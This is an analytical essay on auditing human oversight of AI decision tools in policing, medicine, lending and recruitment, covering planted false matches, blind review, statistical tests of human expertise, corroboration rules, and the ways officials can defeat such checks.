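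The official's mistakes and the software's are unlikely to be fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose each makes five mistakes in the same 100 cases, and three of those mistakes are in the same cases. They then agree in 96 cases, even if the software has no influence on the official. An official whose mistakes were independent of the software's would reach the same 96% by copying it in about 58% of cases and deciding the rest alone. An auditor cannot distinguish these two officials by their agreement rate alone, which is why hiding the output in some cases, as in the Dane County trial, is so valuable.

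Averages can also hide where the copying happens. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another with a click because of a low score. An auditor who looks only at the people hired would see careful decisions, so in recruitment the rejected candidates' files need checking.

### Planted outputs

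Auditors can plant AI outputs they know to be wrong and see whether reviewers catch them. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, to check that their involvement is meaningful.

If detectives follow 80 of 100 planted false matches, the underlying rate is between about 71% and 87%, with a 95% margin of error. That is precise enough to show a serious problem. If a small department plants 20 matches and its detectives follow 16, the observed rate is also 80%, but the range is wider, from about 58% to 92%. Even if detectives reject all 30 planted matches in a test, they might still follow nearly 10% of such matches in the long run.

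Some detectives would make these mistakes without the software, especially if the faces look alike. The auditor should therefore show the same pairs of photographs to other detectives without the software's verdict. If 30% of these detectives say the faces match, compared with 80% of those who saw the verdict, the verdict raised the rate by about 50 percentage points.

To test a ban on sole reliance, the auditor can plant a correct match in a file with no other evidence and see whether the detective requests a warrant. A detective who does so breaks the limit even though the software is right, while one who believes a false match but keeps looking for other evidence obeys it. Because the auditor controls what is in the file, this test also avoids the disagreement about the right answer that worries Laux and Ruschemeier.

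The results depend heavily on which errors the auditor plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. Litvak does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Human reviewers may well have the same trouble noticing what is missing. A police auditor should therefore plant some files that lack an important fact, such as an alibi that nobody checked.

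*Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted specific errors in financial summaries, including figures from the wrong period or company and numbers with transposed digits. It also counted how often an AI reviewer looked up the original figures. A police computer system could similarly record whether a detective opened the work records or travel data that might clear a suspect. Auditors could then tell when a detective had rejected a planted false match by luck, without checking anything.

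### Whether people add information

Planted outputs show what officials do with mistakes. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that instead uses ordinary past decisions, and tests whether they contain useful information that was not in the tool's inputs.

In their notation, X stands for the inputs, Ŷ for the human decision and Y for what eventually happened. If people add nothing, then Y and Ŷ are independent once X is known:

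Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The test has four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same inputs, or very similar ones.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human decisions.
3. Count the mistakes in the shuffled set, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Compare the results with the real decisions. If these contain fewer mistakes than nearly all the shuffled sets, people probably knew something that was not in the inputs.

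Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. The tool was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which doctors calculate from nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. They formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine. Swapping the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair would have added a mistake in 42 pairs, removed a mistake in 2, and made no difference in the other 956. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the 44 pairs in which swapping made a difference should have split about evenly.

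The doctors added this information even though a simple rule would have been more accurate overall: admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79% of patients, while the doctors were right for 55%. But the doctors were being cautious. They admitted about 99% of the patients who turned out to need admission, whereas the rule would have missed more than a quarter of them.

An auditor could check for copying by comparing cases in which the tool gave the same output. If officials' decisions still predict what happens among those cases, the officials are not simply copying the tool. That result would be fairly strong evidence that outsiders can tell whether people contribute, at least for a large group of decisions. It would be much weaker evidence that the officials kept to a weight limit, because an official who copies the tool in 90% of cases and thinks hard about the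 rest could pass the test.

Failing the test does not prove that officials copied, either. Their own impressions may be honest but useless, or the sample may be too small. With only 100 pairs, even the doctors' result was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The test also needs reliable data on outcomes. Hospitals can see whether a discharged patient returns within 30 days, but police often never learn whether a suspect they dropped was guilty. Alur and colleagues warn that their method does not account for decisions that change the outcome. An arrest can lead an innocent person to plead guilty, which would make a bad decision look correct.

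*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, a later paper by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), used a similar idea to find the cases in which human judgement helps. The algorithms were often more accurate than people on average, but people could improve the predictions in some cases, which the researchers could identify in advance. An agency could use such results to direct its reviewers to the files where their judgement can improve the prediction.

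Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that useful information may never change a decision. Suppose a bank gains 1 unit when a customer repays a loan and loses 5 when the customer defaults. It should lend if the risk of default is below one in six, or about 17%. The software estimates the risk at 10%, and the loan officer raises the estimate to 15% after an interview. The officer's estimate may be better, but both estimates are below 17%, so the bank should lend either way.

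If the interview raised the risk to 30%, following the software would produce an expected loss of 0.8 units, compared with zero for refusing. Shah and his co-authors use the term "boundary regret" for this loss from keeping the software's choice after learning what the person knows. They prove that the average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the person.

How often a human's judgment affects the best decision can depend heavily on how bad each kind of mistake is considered to be. One study combined an AI model's estimates with five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays, and looked at the cases in which a radiologist and the model disagreed most. When both kinds of mistake were treated as equally bad, the radiologist's reading made no difference to the best decision in 11% of these cases. When unnecessary treatment was treated as five times as bad as missed disease, the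 same readings made no difference in 97%.

Boundary regret is a good measure of whether human review is worthwhile, but auditing a weight limit requires nearly the opposite calculation. The auditor needs to know what would happen without the software's output, not without the human's contribution. A reviewer who never changes the software's decision may still be fully complying with the limit if the other evidence always supports the same decision.

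### Measuring reliance from first judgements

If officials record a judgement before they see the AI's output, an auditor can tell when they change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this reveals reliance only when the official and the AI initially disagree. In the following invented example, an official makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| Official's first judgement | Software's output | Decisions | Official ends with the software's answer |
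|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the software | Right or wrong | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 30 |

The official overrides the software in 2.5% of cases, but the 100 cases where the two first disagreed are more informative. The official switches to the software's answer in 75% of these, at the same rate whether the software is right or wrong, and so cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes this problem from following the software too often or too rarely.

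For an estimate on a scale, such as a 40% risk of default, the auditor can calculate the weight of advice instead. Both measures are more informative when the auditor eventually learns the correct answer.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of reliance on AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which tested novices, and found several competing measures. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends considering reliance on good and bad advice together, although researchers have often examined them separately. An agency that reports only one of these figures could make careless staff look careful. For example, staff who reject every output never follow a wrong one.

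### Rules that are easier to check

Some rules are much easier to audit because they restrict what an official may do at a particular moment. The Florida Senate's *SB 1202* (2026) would have prohibited a line-up after a facial recognition search unless the police had a basis "independent of the use of facial recognition technology" for suspecting the person. An auditor would only have to check that this evidence was genuine and predated the line-up. The rule would also have prevented the misleading identification, whereas a limit on what can support a warrant applies only after the witness has picked someone.

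Right on Crime, a campaign group, describes two Florida cases that the rule might have prevented. In one, police arrested Robert Dillon after the software reported a 93% match and, two months later, a witness picked him out of a photo line-up. No other evidence connected him with the crime, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

In the other case, police arrested Beau Burgess for fraud at an Orlando hotel, although his time card showed he was at work 70 miles away. Officers had used facial recognition to find a decades-old mugshot of him, and a hotel employee then identified him in a photo line-up. Orlando's policy already barred officers from acting solely on a search result. The police first denied using the software, but an internal investigation later found that they had, which an automatic log of searches would have shown at once.

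The bill died in committee on 13 March 2026, according to the Florida Senate, and neither it nor the matching House bill received a hearing. The House bill would also have required police to document and record identification procedures, according to the Senate's summary. Both requirements would have helped auditors, but the phrase "a basis" is so weak that a detective might have met it by citing the address and the jacket.

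A ban on early line-ups also has drawbacks, because witnesses forget and an honest line-up can clear an innocent suspect. Police should therefore record what the witness remembers before they search. The Senate bill would have required officers to write down a full description of the offender, and the witness's statement would have covered the distance, the lighting and anything that blocked the view. If the description puts the offender's height at five feet six, a match with a man who is six feet two should raise some doubt.

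Auditors can also check a rule that officials must gather the other evidence before they open the AI output. A bank can easily keep a credit score sealed until the loan officer has read the application and entered a provisional decision. The rule is harder to apply to face searches, because a detective cannot investigate a suspect before the software has produced a match. But the detective can decide in advance what evidence would be enough for an arrest.

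A legislature or police force could also list what counts as corroboration of a face recognition match. The list might include fingerprints, DNA, stolen goods and phone records, and exclude line-ups built around the match, an officer's own comparison of the faces, a second face search and common clothing. The rules could require an alibi check as well.

Savigny's objection to fixed values applies to such a list, because some good evidence will not be on it. A supervisor could approve an unlisted item with written reasons, and the auditor could focus on those approvals. This would be less flexible than free evaluation, but two auditors would agree about most files.

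### Ways round the checks

Officials can defeat each of these methods, sometimes without meaning to. The simplest way is to write the reasons after making the decision. A detective who already wants an arrest can find reasons for it in almost any long file. Software can stop people from changing the date of an entry, but it can't stop them from deciding before they look for reasons.

AI makes written reasons even less reliable as evidence of thought. A language model can produce a detailed explanation that mentions every item in the file, and the official may barely read it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which neither a lawyer nor the trial court noticed citations to non-existent court decisions. The trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. An auditor can ask a sample of officials to explain their decisions without notes, or check whether they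 opened the documents they cited. The blind reviewer should also assess the evidence before reading the reasons, so that well-written reasons cannot make weak evidence look strong.

A busy caseworker who must record a first judgement before seeing the software's score might enter "medium risk" for everyone. The auditor can detect this because the first judgements will hardly vary and will predict outcomes no better than chance. A caseworker might also look at the score on a colleague's screen before recording a judgement. Caseworkers are probably seeing scores early if their first judgements agree with the software far more often than judgements do in cases where nobody could see the score.

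Planted cases lose their value once staff recognise them. Suppose detectives would follow 80% of false matches, but recognise half of the planted ones and reject those. The auditor will measure a rate of 40% and think the problem is half as bad as it is. Auditors should base planted files on real past mistakes, replace them often, and look for sudden improvements after the first few days. They should also keep planted cases rare. If the software normally makes one mistake in 100 cases and the auditor plants another five, detectives may become more careful than they are in ordinary work.

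Officials who know that an auditor counts overrides can improve their figures by rejecting a few recommendations at random. This would harm the people affected by those decisions, so no agency should set a target for overrides.

A search can also be missing from the file. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator told police only that someone had "recognized" her, so a review of the file would not find the match. To find it, the agency or company that runs the software would have to compare its list of searches with later arrests.

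### Planting errors in real work

A planted false match could lead to a real arrest if the safeguards fail. The suspect in a planted file should therefore be fictional or a volunteer, and the system should stop any warrant request before it reaches a judge. Somebody must also be able to cancel the test immediately. Without these protections, police should run the test on copies of old files, even though detectives may behave differently when they know nothing is at stake.

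There is more reason for caution in medicine and child protection. If staff know that some warnings are fake, they may hesitate over a real one. A doctor can safely practise on an old scan whose outcome is known, but giving the doctor a false reading for a patient waiting for treatment would be very hard to justify.

An agency should also protect its staff by telling them that it uses planted cases, though not which ones, and by not punishing anyone for a single failure, because one planted case is weak evidence about a person. If good detectives follow one false match in five, a fifth of them will fail a single test.

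Blind review avoids deception but takes more time. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that AI is not worth using if every output must be checked and checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, as it does in work that depends on judgement. Reviewing every file could nearly double the work, but an agency can review a random sample. If officials break the limit in 10% of cases, a sample of 30 files has about a 96% chance of including at least one violation. A department like Detroit's, which ran nine searches in 2025, could review every file that led to a warrant request before making an arrest.

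### Who should keep the records

Managers can also use audit logs to monitor every employee, because the logs record how long each person spends on a file, what they open and how often they disagree with the software. Some of this is useful, because a reviewer who spends a second on each file is plainly not reviewing it. But if managers use the times to demand faster work, staff will have even less time to check the output. The ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time. A sensible arrangement would give managers figures for whole teams and let only the auditor see individual records, unless there is evidence of serious misconduct.

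The records also contain sensitive information about the public, including the faces and names of people whom the software wrongly suggested. Deleting the records quickly protects those people but can destroy evidence that a defendant needs. The Austrian employment service had already deleted its data when a court had to decide how much its counsellors relied on the job-seeker score. Agencies should keep such records at least until the deadline for appeals has passed, and strictly limit who can open them.

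Leaving the only copy of the log with the agency whose decisions are under review would be unwise. Orlando's mistaken denial shows that a police department may not know what its officers have done. The vendor is little better, because it has an interest in hiding the software's mistakes. The system could instead send a copy of each log entry to an inspector or court as soon as an official makes the entry. A cheaper version would send only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry, which would expose any later change. The agency would keep the full record, and a defendant could ask a court for it.

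Private employers will need more outside supervision, because many of them misjudge how automated their decisions are. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The regulator concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. An employer that thinks a person makes its decisions has no obvious reason to keep records that would show otherwise.

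According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, European data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of their coordinated enforcement in 2027. They could start by asking each employer for a random sample of rejected applications, with the times at which a recruiter opened the score and the application.
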